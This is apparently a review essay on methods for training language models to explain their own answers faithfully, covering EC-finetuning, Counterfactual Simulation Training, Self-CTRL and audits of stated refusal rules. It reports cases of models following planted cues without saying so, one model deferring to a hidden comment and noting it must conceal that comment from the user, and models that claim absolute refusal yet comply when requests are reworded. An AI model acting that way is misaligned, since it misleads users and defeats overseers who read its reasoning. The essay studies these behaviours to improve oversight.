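In the training data, Claude-2 had to stick to the starter explanation even if it was wrong, so LLaMA-2 might have learned to answer consistently with its own explanations whether or not they were true. In that case, its explanations of wrong answers should have become more consistent too, but they hardly did. A simpler account is that explanations and follow-up answers agree when both rely on the same true facts. A model that has learned when two films came out can use those dates in both an explanation and a follow-up answer,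 whereas a made-up date may change from one question to the next. If so, some of the gain reflects better knowledge.

Chen and colleagues counter that the consistency gain differs from what ordinary fine-tuning achieves, because the datasets that gained most in consistency were not the ones that gained most in accuracy (the correlation between the two improvements was 0.001). But the correlation seems to rest on just eleven datasets, since recalculating it from the rounded scores in their results table gives practically the same value. With so few datasets, they could easily miss a fairly strong relationship. They also used accuracy on the original questions, but the relevant measure here is accuracy on the follow-up questions, which they don't report.

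Chen and colleagues also tested whether consistent explanations tend to accompany correct answers on individual questions. The average correlation between consistency and correctness rose from 0.10 to 0.19 after EC-finetuning. They propose using inconsistency as a warning that an answer may be wrong, but it would be a very weak warning for any single answer, because a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in correctness. The strongest correlation, on Natural Questions, was only 0.30.

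### Is the score itself reliable?

Chen and colleagues checked the consistency score in three ways. First, they computed it with 14 combinations of explanation format and question-writing method. Some explanations listed only facts, while others added reasoning. The question-writing model produced either twenty questions in a list or one at a time, under two slightly different prompts. Scores ranged from 82.9 to 88.8, with standard errors of two to three points, and the authors call the measure stable.

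The 5.9-point range across the variations is wider than the average gain on the unseen datasets. This wouldn't matter if each variation changed both models' scores equally, but the published check reports only one score per variation and doesn't compare the baseline with the EC-finetuned model, so we can't tell whether the gain would hold under a different method. Thirteen of the 14 variations used GPT-4 to write the questions. The only one that used GPT-3 scored 83.2, compared with 87.7 for GPT-4 under the same settings.

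The variations were mostly in prompts and formats. The questions' subject matter seems to matter more, judging from the gap between MedQA-Diff and MedQA-Sim. The type of question also mattered in Hong and Roth's study. On follow-ups that GPT-4 wrote for StrategyQA, the kind of follow-up EC-finetuning uses, people predicted the model's answers correctly 46% of the time without explanations and 47% with them.

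Across the seven unseen datasets, correlations between explanation length and consistency lay between −0.07 and +0.08 for both the baseline and the EC-finetuned model, and none was statistically significant. A model therefore couldn't score well just by writing longer or shorter explanations. It might still do so by writing narrower ones, because a short explanation can be broad. "All birds can fly", for example, covers thousands of species.

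Chen and colleagues tested whether Claude-2 could stand in for a human reader. Six people and Claude-2 independently answered 100 follow-up questions drawn from the seven datasets. Claude-2 agreed with people 73.5% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (73.8%).

It was not very precise, though. Two readers of the same explanation disagreed about its implications roughly a quarter of the time. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, 73.8% agreement would be a kappa of about 0.48, close to the 0.504 that Chen and colleagues measured between people in 2023. Hong and Roth's own simulator matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time.

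On the same seven datasets, the baseline LLaMA-2 model answered follow-up questions without being given the earlier explanation, and its answers matched Claude-2's predictions 76.1% of the time. People who were given the explanation matched Claude-2 73.5% of the time. These rates aren't strictly comparable, since the human sample was small and Chen and colleagues don't say how they treated "unknown". But the figures suggest that LLaMA-2 and Claude-2 often agreed because they had learned the same facts.

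### What else could have raised the score?

EC-finetuning's evaluation doesn't test how well Claude-2 predicts LLaMA-2's answers without seeing the explanations, so some of its correct predictions may not depend on them. As an extreme case, suppose Claude-2 ignored the explanations and gave the true answer to every follow-up question. The consistency score would then equal LLaMA-2's accuracy on those questions, and any training that taught LLaMA-2 more facts would raise the score, even if its explanations stayed the same.

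Simulators do seem to behave somewhat like this. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. They chose test cases so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 50%. Simulators that saw only a task description and the category names scored above 70% on several datasets. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier.

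Adding explanations usually changed few of the simulators' predictions. In one case, one explanation listed words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth" as evidence for the category "dentist", and another listed "Ph.D." and "professor" as evidence against it. Simulators scored 71.2% on average with either explanation. Poché and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the simulators ignored the explanations. The explanations they tested also differed in kind from LLaMA-2's, so the study shows that the problem is realistic but doesn't show that it affected EC-finetuning.

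Claude-2 was the simulator and also wrote the training answers, so LLaMA-2 could become more consistent just by becoming more like Claude-2, for instance by learning the same weight for a dollar bill. The baseline had neither the exposure to Claude-2's answers nor the extra practice.

The best evidence against these objections is the run in which LLaMA-2 wrote its own training data. Claude-2 contributed no facts or phrasing, yet consistency on StrategyQA still rose by 4.4% in relative terms. From the baseline of 76.0, that would be about 3.3 points, compared with 7.8 when GPT-4 and Claude-2 wrote the data. So the method probably improves consistency even without a stronger model's help, although more than half of the gain on StrategyQA seems to have depended on that help. The run doesn't show whether practice on any extra yes/no questions would have had the same effect.

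A smaller worry is that GPT-4 wrote the follow-up questions for both training and testing, so LLaMA-2 had practised on questions in the style of the test. This practice could improve its answers without improving its explanations. The gain on paraphrases, which Chen and colleagues don't describe as part of the training data, suggests that familiarity with the question style doesn't explain all of the improvement. Still, questions written by people, or by a model not used in training, would have made a cleaner test.

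The missing generality score also matters because training may have raised consistency by making explanations narrower, as in the example about The Flash. The 2023 study found no link between generality and consistency, but it compared explanations from models that hadn't been trained for consistency, and such training could create a link. Even without a full generality score, it would help to compare the share of follow-up questions that Claude-2 marked "unknown" before and after training. If that share rose, the explanations probably implied less.

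Later experiments confirm that this type of score can rise without better explanations. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) had Llama-3.1-8B describe which requests it would refuse, then had Google's Gemini write requests that Llama should refuse according to that description. Llama refused 36% of them before it was trained to follow its own descriptions and 62% afterward. But a comparison model did slightly better, even though the judge that rewarded its responses during training was not shown the descriptions. In a separate test with a no-explanation control, the descriptions from the model trained to follow them made Gemini's predictions worse, with a normalized simulatability gain of −0.29, down from −0.09 before training.

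Hase and Potts found something similar on two of the four datasets where they tried to improve a model's reasoning with general follow-up questions. The simulator became more accurate on all four, but on those two, moral judgements and law, it did so even without seeing the reasoning, so the improvement there came from more predictable answers. If they had tested the simulator only with the reasoning shown, all four results would have looked like better reasoning.

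### Larger and later tests

EC-finetuning's results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from one 13-billion-parameter model released in 2023, and Chen and colleagues list not testing larger models among the study's limitations. No published replication on a larger or newer model appears to exist.

Hase and Potts ran the closest thing to a larger test, on models of up to 235 billion parameters, though their method uses a reward and applies to reasoning written before the answer. Their average gain on general follow-up questions was about 2 points. They made the test harder by keeping only questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator couldn't succeed just by answering correctly itself. EC-finetuning's evaluation didn't filter questions this way, and its gains might well have been smaller if it had.

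Hase and Potts saw no gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They suggest that a model's reasoning is more useful for predicting its answers when a task involves applying a skill or process than when it involves recalling particular facts. This is discouraging for EC-finetuning, because most of its datasets test factual knowledge. For example, knowing why a model gave one medical answer may not help much in predicting which other medical facts it has learned.

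Karvonen and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to train models to report what caused their behaviour transferred only narrowly, for example from one dataset to another. EC-finetuning's transfer is narrow in this way. Their own attempt to train models to write open-ended explanations of unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations had weak and mixed results.

Results were more hopeful in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), which trained models on one-word explanations that were likely to be faithful. The researchers built these explanations using a feature attribution method, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's answer. Faithfulness improved on three classification tasks and in three styles of explanation, and the benefit of training on one style carried over to the others. There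 were also signs of improvement on longer explanations and on tasks outside the training data. This supports the idea that training on explanations can carry over to new tasks, but it doesn't show how much of EC-finetuning's 3.3-point gain came from better explanations.

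## Can explanations be rewarded for predicting the model's own answers?

EC-finetuning starts from an explanation and trains LLaMA-2 on answers that fit it. The alternative is to keep the model's own answer and reward explanations that would have let a reader predict it. If a model answers that penguins can't fly, training should penalize the explanation "all birds can fly" and reward "most birds can fly, apart from a few heavy or flightless kinds".

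In February 2026, Hase and Potts posted a method based on this idea, called Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST). It is closely related to EC-finetuning, but it trains the chain of thought instead of post-hoc explanations. Its reward is based on the prediction test that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023.

Chain of thought was chosen because developers increasingly have people or other models read a model's reasoning to catch it cheating or flattering the user. That works only if the reasoning mentions what swayed the answer, which it often doesn't.

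### The five steps

CST runs in rounds, and each round has five steps:

1. The researchers pair each original question with a counterfactual input.
2. The model being trained answers both questions in separate calls, writing its reasoning each time. It cannot see one question while answering the other.
3. A simulator predicts the model's answer to the counterfactual input twice, once after reading the model's reasoning on the original question and once without it.
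4. Where the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, a language model rewrites it until the simulator gets the answer right, or gives up after ten attempts.
5. The model trains on the results, learning to write more of the reasoning that worked and less of the reasoning that failed.

The pairs come in two kinds, and Hase and Potts trained separate models on each. In the first kind, the original question contains a cue that suggests an answer, and the counterfactual input is the same question without the cue. In the second, a language model writes a new follow-up question, much as GPT-4 did for EC-finetuning.

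The six training cues included a tick mark, a fabricated answer key and the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. Another was a code-style comment beside an option, which marked it as the correct answer and included a request that the language model not see the comment. All questions had two options, and the cue pointed to the wrong one 80% of the time, because a cue has no visible effect when it matches the answer the model would have given anyway.

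The second prediction in step 3 is the no-explanation control. In CST it also affects the reward:

| Prediction with the reasoning | Prediction without it | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | positive | 5 |
| right | right | positive | ordinary |
| wrong | wrong | negative | ordinary |
| wrong | right | negative | 5 |

Reasoning therefore receives a larger reward when it corrects a wrong guess than when it accompanies a right one, and the largest penalty when it turns a right guess into a wrong one. A simpler scheme, which fine-tuned the model on all reasoning that led to a right prediction and ignored the rest, worked less well.

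A simulator that doesn't see the model's reasoning rarely guesses that a cue changed the answer, so the heavily weighted positive examples are mostly ones where the model followed the cue and wrote that it had. Training on them encourages the model to disclose a cue's influence, but also to follow cues. Hase and Potts settled on a weight of 5 because sufficiently large models then followed cues about as often as before.

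### Rewriting the reasoning

The rewriter is an untrained copy of the same model. It receives the original and counterfactual questions, along with the answer and reasoning for each. It must rewrite the original reasoning so that a reader could predict the counterfactual answer, without changing the original answer or mentioning the counterfactual question.

With cues, the rewriter gets much more specific instructions. It is told what the cue was and compares the model's answers with and without it. If the answers differ, the rewriter must argue for the answer the model gives without the cue, then state that the model will change that answer because of the cue. If they are the same, it must state that the cue had no effect. The training data therefore includes both kinds of statement, and the model has to learn which one is true in a given case.

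The loss in step 5 has two parts. For positive examples it falls as the model becomes more likely to write that text, as in EC-finetuning. For negative examples it falls as the model becomes less likely to write it. Schematically:

loss = weighted loss on positive examples + λ × weighted loss on negative examples

Here λ controls how much the negative examples count. Hase and Potts tried 0.1, 0.4 and 1, saw little difference and used 0.4.

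They also added some of the counterfactual inputs to the training data, with the model's own reasoning and answers as positive examples. This was meant to keep those answers from drifting while the reasoning changed. EC-finetuning doesn't try to keep the follow-up answers fixed, since changing them is one of the ways it works.

### A worked example

One published example is a physics question about how much stronger the Sun's pull on Mars would be if the Sun were twice as massive. Option A is "four times as much" and option B is "twice as much". B is right, because the force is proportional to the Sun's mass. The cue is the comment marking A as correct.

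The comment changed the answer given by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, from B to A. But the model's reasoning before training contained only an assertion that A was correct.

If this item came up in training, a simulator without the reasoning would see that the model chose A and would probably predict A again. The original reasoning gives it no basis for changing that prediction. A rewrite that followed the instructions would first show that twice the mass means twice the pull, then say that the model will choose A because of the comment. From that, the simulator could infer that the model would choose B if the comment were removed.

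| What the simulator reads | Its prediction | Model's answer without the cue | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | A | B | (control) |
| Original reasoning added | A | B | negative, ordinary weight |
| Rewritten reasoning added | B | B | positive, weight 5 |

After CST, gpt-oss-120b wrote reasoning of this kind by itself. It worked out that the force would double, wrote that the marked answer "seems wrong physically", and chose A anyway because it treated the comment as an instruction. It also wrote that it must not show the comment to the user.

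So the training left the wrong answer in place but made its cause visible in the reasoning. This is considerably more useful to a developer checking whether a model defers to planted answers, though it doesn't help a student who sees only the final letter.

### How well did it work with cues?

Plain accuracy would be a poor way to score this test. On MMLU, the cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answer about 35% of the time, so a simulator that always predicted "same answer" would be right about 65% of the time without detecting any cue's influence.

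Hase and Potts therefore report the *G-mean*, a geometric mean of two success rates:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate))

Recall is the share of cue-changed answers that the simulator predicts will change. The false alarm rate is the share of unaffected answers that it predicts will change. The simulator that always predicts "same answer" has a recall of 0, so its G-mean is 0. A simulator that always predicts a change also has a G-mean of 0, because its false alarm rate is 1.

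CST raised the G-mean by between 31 and 48 points on four datasets: SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence implies another; two sets of moral judgements; and a set of law questions. On SNLI, training raised recall, the share of cue-changed answers that a reader could detect from the reasoning, from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

These figures aren't quite consistent. A recall of 12% caps the G-mean at about 35%, and a recall of 87% with under 3% false alarms gives at least 92%. That is a gain of at least 57 points, which is above the 31-to-48 range. The recall figures and the range probably come from different runs or different averages, but the improvement is very large either way.

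The gain also came from the reasoning. The simulator's score without the reasoning stayed flat on all four datasets, so the answers had not simply become easier to guess. In a run on school science questions, seeing the reasoning raised the simulator's G-mean only from 57.0% to 61.3% before training, but from 57.2% to 83.7% after training.

The skill carried over to subjects outside the training data. When Hase and Potts trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on MMLU questions with cues and tested it elsewhere, the G-mean rose on every dataset:

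| Test questions | Before CST | After CST | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (the training dataset) | 51.0 | 79.1 | 28.1 |
| ARC, school science | 54.7 | 89.8 | 35.1 |
| Everyday moral judgements | 35.8 | 63.6 | 27.8 |
| MedQA, medical exams | 24.7 | 71.8 | 47.1 |

It also carried over to new cues. The six cues that appeared only in testing included a memory of learning the answer at school, a plea from someone whose boss was about to fire them, and a tip from a ouija board. None looks much like a tick mark or an answer key, but in all of them, as in the training cues, something in the prompt recommends an option. A model could therefore do well by finding the recommendation and writing whether it will follow it.

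That skill is useful and harder than it sounds, because a model that claimed to follow every recommendation would constantly raise false alarms. But it is narrower than a general ability to report what produced an answer. Hase and Potts acknowledge that the cues are somewhat artificial and work better as a testing ground than as a realistic benchmark.

Model size helped only after training. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B-A22B differ almost sixtyfold in size, but both started with a G-mean of about 35% on the new cues. CST raised the smaller model to 61% and the larger to 70%. The middle-sized Qwen3-30B-A3B did about as well as the largest. It disclosed a cue's influence more often when there was one, but also claimed an influence more often when there was none.

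### Do simpler methods do as well?

The easiest alternative is to prompt the model for better explanations. Hase and Potts tested four instructions on Qwen3-235B-A22B, telling it to start from general principles, to account for its reasoning exhaustively, to be faithful as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, or to write reasoning that would pass a simulation test described in detail in the prompt. The last worked best, raising the G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 for CST.

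The gain from describing the test suggests that the untrained model could already sometimes detect that a cue had decided its answer. For gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning style barely responds to instructions, the researchers varied the reasoning-effort setting instead. More effort did not steadily improve results, and CST beat the best setting by 35 points.

Another alternative is verbalization fine-tuning, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2025 to train models to mention cues. A second model reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges the cue as a reason for the answer. CST instead judges the reasoning only by whether it leads to the right prediction. When Hase and Potts compared the two on MMLU, CST had better recall and fewer false alarms.

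An explanation can mention a cue without showing that the cue changed the answer. In one legal question, a diner sets fire to waste paper as a distraction so that he can leave without paying, and the model must choose which theory makes him guilty of arson. Qwen3-235B-A22B answered A on its own, but B when the prompt said that the Stanford professor Robert Sapolsky favoured B. Before training, its reasoning noted that Sapolsky's field was neuroscience, then made a legal case for B as if his opinion were irrelevant. A reader would have expected the model to answer B even without his opinion in the prompt. After CST, the model argued for A and then wrote that it would defer to Sapolsky's judgement.

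A third alternative keeps CST's reward but drops the rewriting. In pure reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at each question, and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. Hase and Potts compared this with their own method on gpt-oss-120b:

| | With rewriting | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per question | 1 | 8 |
| Time to reach a G-mean of 78% | 2 hours | more than 10 hours |
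| G-mean on new cues | 81% | about 67% |
| Average length of reasoning (137 words before) | 133 words | 187 words |

If anything, the comparison favoured reinforcement learning. The researchers gave it a simulator that reasons before predicting, because it did very poorly with their default simulator. Reinforcement learning was probably slow because it can only strengthen what the model already writes. If the model almost never writes that a cue changed its answer, eight attempts may not contain any good examples, whereas the rewriter can supply one nearly every time.

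Longer reasoning tends to contain more of what a simulator needs, so rewarding successful prediction also pushes the model to write more. The rewritten version did better with slightly fewer words, so the extra length wasn't necessary.

A small CST run with 800 training questions and two rounds costs about six dollars and takes two and a half hours. It raised gpt-oss-20b's G-mean from 47% to 82%, although that result comes from a single run. In the main experiments, which included no training for correct answers, CST usually lowered accuracy by a percentage point or two.

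### Cues against an answer

The clearest failure came with cues that argue against an option, which Hase and Potts call *dissuading cues*, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect or a professor's opinion that it was wrong. These cues changed Qwen3-235B-A22B's answers 18% of the time, almost as often as ordinary cues did (22%).

Training on ordinary cues raised the G-mean from 34% to 72%. Training on four dissuading cues raised it only from 53% to 57% on new questions with the same cues, even though the model learned its training examples perfectly.

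Hase and Potts connect this failure to older evidence that language models handle negation badly. That may be the cause, but the result still weakens any broad claim about what CST teaches. Each question had two options, so a mark against A amounts to a mark in favour of B, and a model that had learned to recognize what changed its answer should have handled both kinds of mark. If the model had learned only to spot a recommendation and report whether it followed it, that would explain both the success with ouija boards and the failure here.

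Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers swapped the two questions, so that the original had no cue and the counterfactual question had one of the six. To help the simulator, the model now had to explain how a cue would affect its answer before seeing one, so it ended up guessing which cue to discuss. If it explained how it would treat a comment beside an option, but the counterfactual question quoted a professor, the explanation didn't help the simulator.

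This shows a limit of the method more than a failure of the model, because nobody could have known which cue was coming. The reward can only teach a model to explain the features that it can predict will matter in the follow-up question.

### Follow-up questions without cues

The second kind of training is closer to the problem EC-finetuning addresses. A language model writes a new question to test whether the first model answers consistently with its stated reasoning and whether that reasoning leaves anything out. The question must make sense by itself and have a clear right answer.

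Training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points, and only part of that gain came from better reasoning. On SNLI, the reasoning added 1.5 points to the simulator's accuracy before training and 2.4 afterward. On a set of judgements about whether a reason is fair, its contribution rose from 1.5 points to 3. These increases are statistically reliable, but a reader would hardly notice them in practice.

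On the datasets about everyday moral judgements and law, only the answers became more predictable, possibly because of the material that Hase and Potts added to keep answers stable. The models were often uncertain on these datasets, so the researchers used the majority vote of three samples as the answer to each counterfactual input. Training a model on its own majority answers could well make its answers less erratic.

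On MMLU, where there was no gain, the simulator's accuracy fell slightly both with and without the reasoning. A 2025 study by Limpijankit and colleagues gives some support to the view that reasoning helps a reader less with factual questions. According to Poché and colleagues, the study found the same contrast between skills and knowledge when models wrote longer texts instead of choosing an option.

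Another possible explanation is that the simulator was more accurate from the start on MMLU, because follow-up questions on which it and the model disagreed were hard to find. This left less room for the reasoning to help. Both explanations could be true, and the results don't distinguish between them.

One success on SNLI resembles the penguin problem. The question was whether a man with a backpack who is looking at white objects on the ground must be hiking. The model answered no. Before training, it reasoned that he might be on a street, which suggests the answer would change if he were somewhere people hike. But the model still answered no when the follow-up question put him on a mountain trail. After CST, it explained the original answer by saying that he could just be standing there. That applies equally well on a trail, and the simulator correctly predicted the answer to the follow-up.

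A second example is less convincing. A parent has stopped taking a son camping "because he knows how to swim", and the model rejects this as a reason. The follow-up question changes the reason to the son not knowing how to swim, and the model rejects that too. Before training, nothing in the model's reasoning on the first question would have helped the simulator predict this. After training, the reasoning included the remark that being unable to swim wouldn't prevent the boy from attending camp.

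That remark has little bearing on a boy who can swim. It helped because it happened to be relevant to the follow-up question. The rewriter's instructions allow such additions if they make the reasoning more general. A model trained on these rewrites has to guess which additions will be useful for questions it hasn't seen, as it had to guess which cue was coming in the swapped experiment. Hase and Potts suggest this is one reason the gains without cues were so much smaller.

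Rewriting was also harder with model-written questions. Only 70% to 80% of rewrites led the simulator to the right answer after ten attempts, whereas nearly all eventually did with cues. To find enough good examples, the researchers had the model write sixteen attempts of its own for each question. The version of CST that worked best on these questions therefore combined rewriting with reinforcement learning.

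Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between training on cues and training on model-written questions. For example, a model that had learned to disclose a professor's influence was no better at giving reasons that hold up on a related question. The 31-to-48-point gains therefore show that this kind of reward can work very well when a single visible feature decides the answer, but they give little reason to expect similar gains for explanations like "all birds can fly", where a follow-up question could test any part of the claim.

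### An earlier attempt, and a separate explainer

In 2020, Hase and colleagues tried rewarding explanations that helped predict a model's answers, in the same work that introduced the adjustment for leakage. They trained two copies of T5, a small language model from Google, together in a game. One copy answered questions and explained its answers, while the other acted as the simulator.

The simulator had to predict the answer to the question that the explanation was about, so the easiest way to win would have been to state the answer in the explanation. To prevent this, the reward included a penalty:

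reward = α × p(answer | question, explanation) − (1 − α) × p(answer | explanation)

The simulator assigns both probabilities, and α sets the balance between them. The first is high when the explanation and the question together indicate the model's answer, and the second is high when the explanation alone reveals it. As in CST, the researchers rewarded the explanations and did not train the answers to agree with the simulator.

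Rewarding explanations for predicting the model's own answers barely worked. The researchers tried two training methods, and the one using reinforcement learning was unstable. The other reduced leakage, in one case from 86% of explanations to 75%, but only one of its four changes in the leakage-adjusted score was statistically significant. That score rose from −15.8 to −10.1, which means the simulator still predicted worse with the improved explanations than without them.

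Hase and colleagues acknowledged a further risk, that training the two models together may lead them to use words in a way that works between them but means little to people. CST avoids this problem because its simulator doesn't change during training.

The 2020 study also supports rewarding explanations for predicting answers rather than for winning people's approval. When people rated the explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. After adjusting for this leakage, the ratings had no clear relationship with how much an explanation helped the simulator.

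*Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (Malladi and Srivastava, ICML 2026) trains a separate model, OPeX, to explain another model's behaviour, whereas both methods above train a model to explain itself. OPeX has 8 billion parameters and learns by a form of reinforcement learning that scores several explanations of the same behaviour and favours those that score above the group's average.

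The reward combines *recoverability*, which measures whether an explanation reproduces the other model's predictions on examples OPeX has seen, and *simulatability*, which measures whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs. OPeX scored about 0.99 on recoverability and 0.85 on simulatability, ahead of much larger models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B and of explanations written by people. In user studies, its explanations improved people's accuracy by 15% over strong alternatives.

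The user studies are the most valuable part of this work because CST's results depend on simulators that are themselves language models. The 0.85 is harder to interpret because it is not a gain over a no-explanation control, so it can't be compared with CST's gains. An outside explainer also sees only the other model's behaviour. It can find a rule that fits that behaviour, but it has no access to any reasons the model might have been able to give.

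OPeX changes only the explanations, and CST tries to keep the follow-up answers unchanged. Pres and colleagues likewise score an explanation by how well a simulator can use it to predict a model's sampled behaviour, but their method can also train the behaviour to fit the explanation.

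## Should training change the explanation or the behaviour?

A model might explain that all birds can fly and then deny that penguins can. Training can remove this mismatch by changing the model's explanations to fit its behaviour (*explanation training*) or by changing its behaviour to fit its explanations (*behaviour training*).

In the penguin example, training should clearly change the explanation, because the answer was right and the explanation was wrong. The choice is harder when the explanation states a principle. Pres and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B how it handles requests that involve discrimination, and it replied that it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes. It then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-western thinkers. An auditor who wants to know what this model will do needs a more accurate explanation, but a company that has promised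 its customers that the model follows the stated rule needs the behaviour to change.

EC-finetuning is closer to behaviour training because Chen and colleagues wrote follow-up answers to fit a fixed explanation, although some of LLaMA-2's explanations changed as well. Counterfactual Simulation Training is explanation training. Hase and Potts are "agnostic about what counts as good evidence" and ask only that the reasoning disclose what the model relied on. The trained model may therefore still defer to a professor's opinion, whereas behaviour training would aim for the same answer with or without that opinion.

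Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call training that changes the explanation self-description and training that changes the behaviour self-alignment. They expect each to help the other, because a well-behaved model should be easier to explain and a model that explains itself should be easier to control.

### How far do stated rules and behaviour differ?

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) measured the mismatch in four widely used models. Each model described its policy on 45 categories of harmful request. A judge model sorted the descriptions into absolute rules (always refuse), rules with exceptions, and "opaque" answers too vague to test. In separate conversations, the models answered requests from those categories without seeing the policies they had described.

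| Model | Absolute rules | Opaque answers | Behaviour matched the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 13 of 45 | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 0 | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 0 | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 of 45 | 0 | 24.5% |

In most violations, a model had claimed to refuse without exception and then complied. Rewording the harmful requests lowered Llama's refusal rate from 56% to 19%.

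The most consistent model, o4-mini, gave no clear policy for 29% of the categories. Mittal interprets this as a failure to articulate a policy, but Mittal's example of an opaque answer is "I'm sorry, but I can't share that", so o4-mini may have refused to describe rules it could have stated. Its 80% consistency figure also excludes those categories, much as the consistency score excludes questions whose answers the explanation doesn't imply.

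Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found a similar bias in twelve models. They asked each model how often it would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared its predictions with measured rates. For behaviours that would be harmful at a high rate, a model's prediction for itself was on average 15 percentage points lower than its prediction for "capable AI agents in general".

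The model's explanations therefore tend to describe better behaviour than the model shows. Training has to either make the explanations describe the worse behaviour accurately or improve the behaviour to match the explanations.

### One objective for both

Self-CTRL, which Pres and colleagues at MIT published in June 2026, can do either or both. The model answers a concrete request x with a behaviour b. Separately, it answers a general question m, about how it handles requests of that kind, with an explanation e. It doesn't see one answer while writing the other. A consistency function, φ(e, b), gives a high score when the explanation fits the behaviour, and training minimizes:

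loss = −average of φ(e, b)

The score can come from a judge or a separate program, so the trainer can't calculate directly how a small change in the model's parameters would affect it. Self-CTRL uses a policy gradient, a standard technique from reinforcement learning that needs only samples and their scores:

gradient of the loss = −average of [(∇ log p(b | x) + ∇ log p(e | m)) × φ(e, b)]

Here p is the probability that the model gives to a text, and ∇ is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the quantity after it fastest. Training moves against the gradient of the loss. The term with b therefore makes high-scoring behaviours more likely, and the term with e does the same for high-scoring explanations. Keeping only the behaviour term gives behaviour training, and keeping only the explanation term gives explanation training. A weight λ mixes them:

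loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

At λ = 0 only explanations change, at λ = 1 only behaviours do, and at λ = 0.5 both change equally.

The trainer samples a group of explanations and scores each one against the same reference behaviour, normally the model's most probable response to the request. It then makes the explanations that score above the group's average more likely. It trains behaviours the same way, using the model's most probable explanation as the reference.

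Using a single reference takes little compute but loses information. If a model refuses a request slightly more often than it complies, training may reward an explanation that describes a refusal. Pres and colleagues note that scoring every explanation against every sampled behaviour would better capture this variation.

Explanation training also has to keep the behaviour from changing, because the same parameters produce both. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make narrow predictions about themselves, but their behaviour changed too, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before training. Self-CTRL's one-sided versions reduce this drift by saving samples from the original model and penalizing the trained model if it becomes less likely to produce them.

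### Coins with a hidden bias

The first experiment used imaginary coins, for which φ is a simple calculation. The behaviour is a series of flips that the model writes for a named coin. The explanation is a short program that gives the coin's probability of heads. The score is the log likelihood of the flips under that probability, which is higher when the flips are less surprising.

Suppose the model writes 7 heads and 3 tails. Using natural logarithms, a stated bias of 0.7 gives 7 × log 0.7 + 3 × log 0.3, or about −6.1. A stated bias of 0.5 gives 10 × log 0.5, or about −6.9. Pres and colleagues divide by the number of flips:

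| Stated probability of heads | Log likelihood of the 10 flips | Score per flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −6.93 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | −6.11 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | −7.65 | −0.765 |

If these were the three candidates, the average score would be −0.690, and training would make "0.7" more likely and "0.9" less likely. Stating the actual share of heads gives the highest score, so the model does best by reporting its own behaviour accurately.

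The same reward would work poorly for training behaviour. With the stated bias fixed at 0.7, ten heads in a row would score −0.357 per flip, better than the score for the expected seven heads. If training could change both the flips and the stated bias, the model could reach a perfect score of 0 by always writing heads and stating a probability of 1. The researchers trained only the explanation here, with a penalty to keep the flips as they were.

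There were 100 coins, with biases between 0.1 and 0.9. Llama-3.1-8B first learned to imitate flips from all of them, but it learned to state the true bias of only half:

| Group | Coins | Trained on flips | Trained on the true bias | Self-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supervised | 50 | yes | yes | no |
| Experimental | 40 | yes | no | yes |
| Held-out | 10 | yes | no | no |

The measure of success was R², which is 1 when every stated bias equals the share of heads in the model's own flips. It is 0 when the statements are no more accurate than giving the average share for every coin, and negative when they are less accurate. R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the experimental coins and from 0.24 to 0.64 on the held-out coins.

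For comparison, the researchers trained another model on the true biases of all 90 coins outside the held-out group. Its R² on the held-out coins was 0.62, so rewarding the model for predicting its own flips worked about as well on those coins as giving it the right answers for the others. When measured against the true biases instead of the model's flips, the comparison model scored slightly higher, with an R² of 0.69 compared with 0.63.

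The held-out result matters most because a model could do well on the experimental coins by memorizing a number for each. Self-CTRL did about equally well on both groups, which suggests the model learned something more general about turning its flipping habits into a number. But ten coins and one training run are not much evidence for comparing scores as close as 0.64 and 0.62. The result also shows transfer only from one coin to another, with the same question and form of answer.

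### Rules about refusing requests

The second experiment used rules written in ordinary language. The requests came from SpecEval, a dataset that tests whether models follow published principles. Pres and colleagues sorted 46 principles into ten categories, such as privacy, civil liberties and hostile communication. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 756 requests from eight categories and kept the other two, hate speech and vulnerable audiences, for testing.

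For each category, the model had two or three sentences to state what it would not generate, what it would generate, and under what conditions. This format draws on Mittal's audit.

No formula can determine whether a response fits such a rule, so a jury of eight Llama models judged it. Four were instructed to favour one school of ethics each (utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics or care ethics), and the other four to reject one each. Each judge estimated the probability that the response complied with the rule, and φ was the average of these estimates. The idea was that judges with opposed values would disagree about a vague rule but agree about a precise one.

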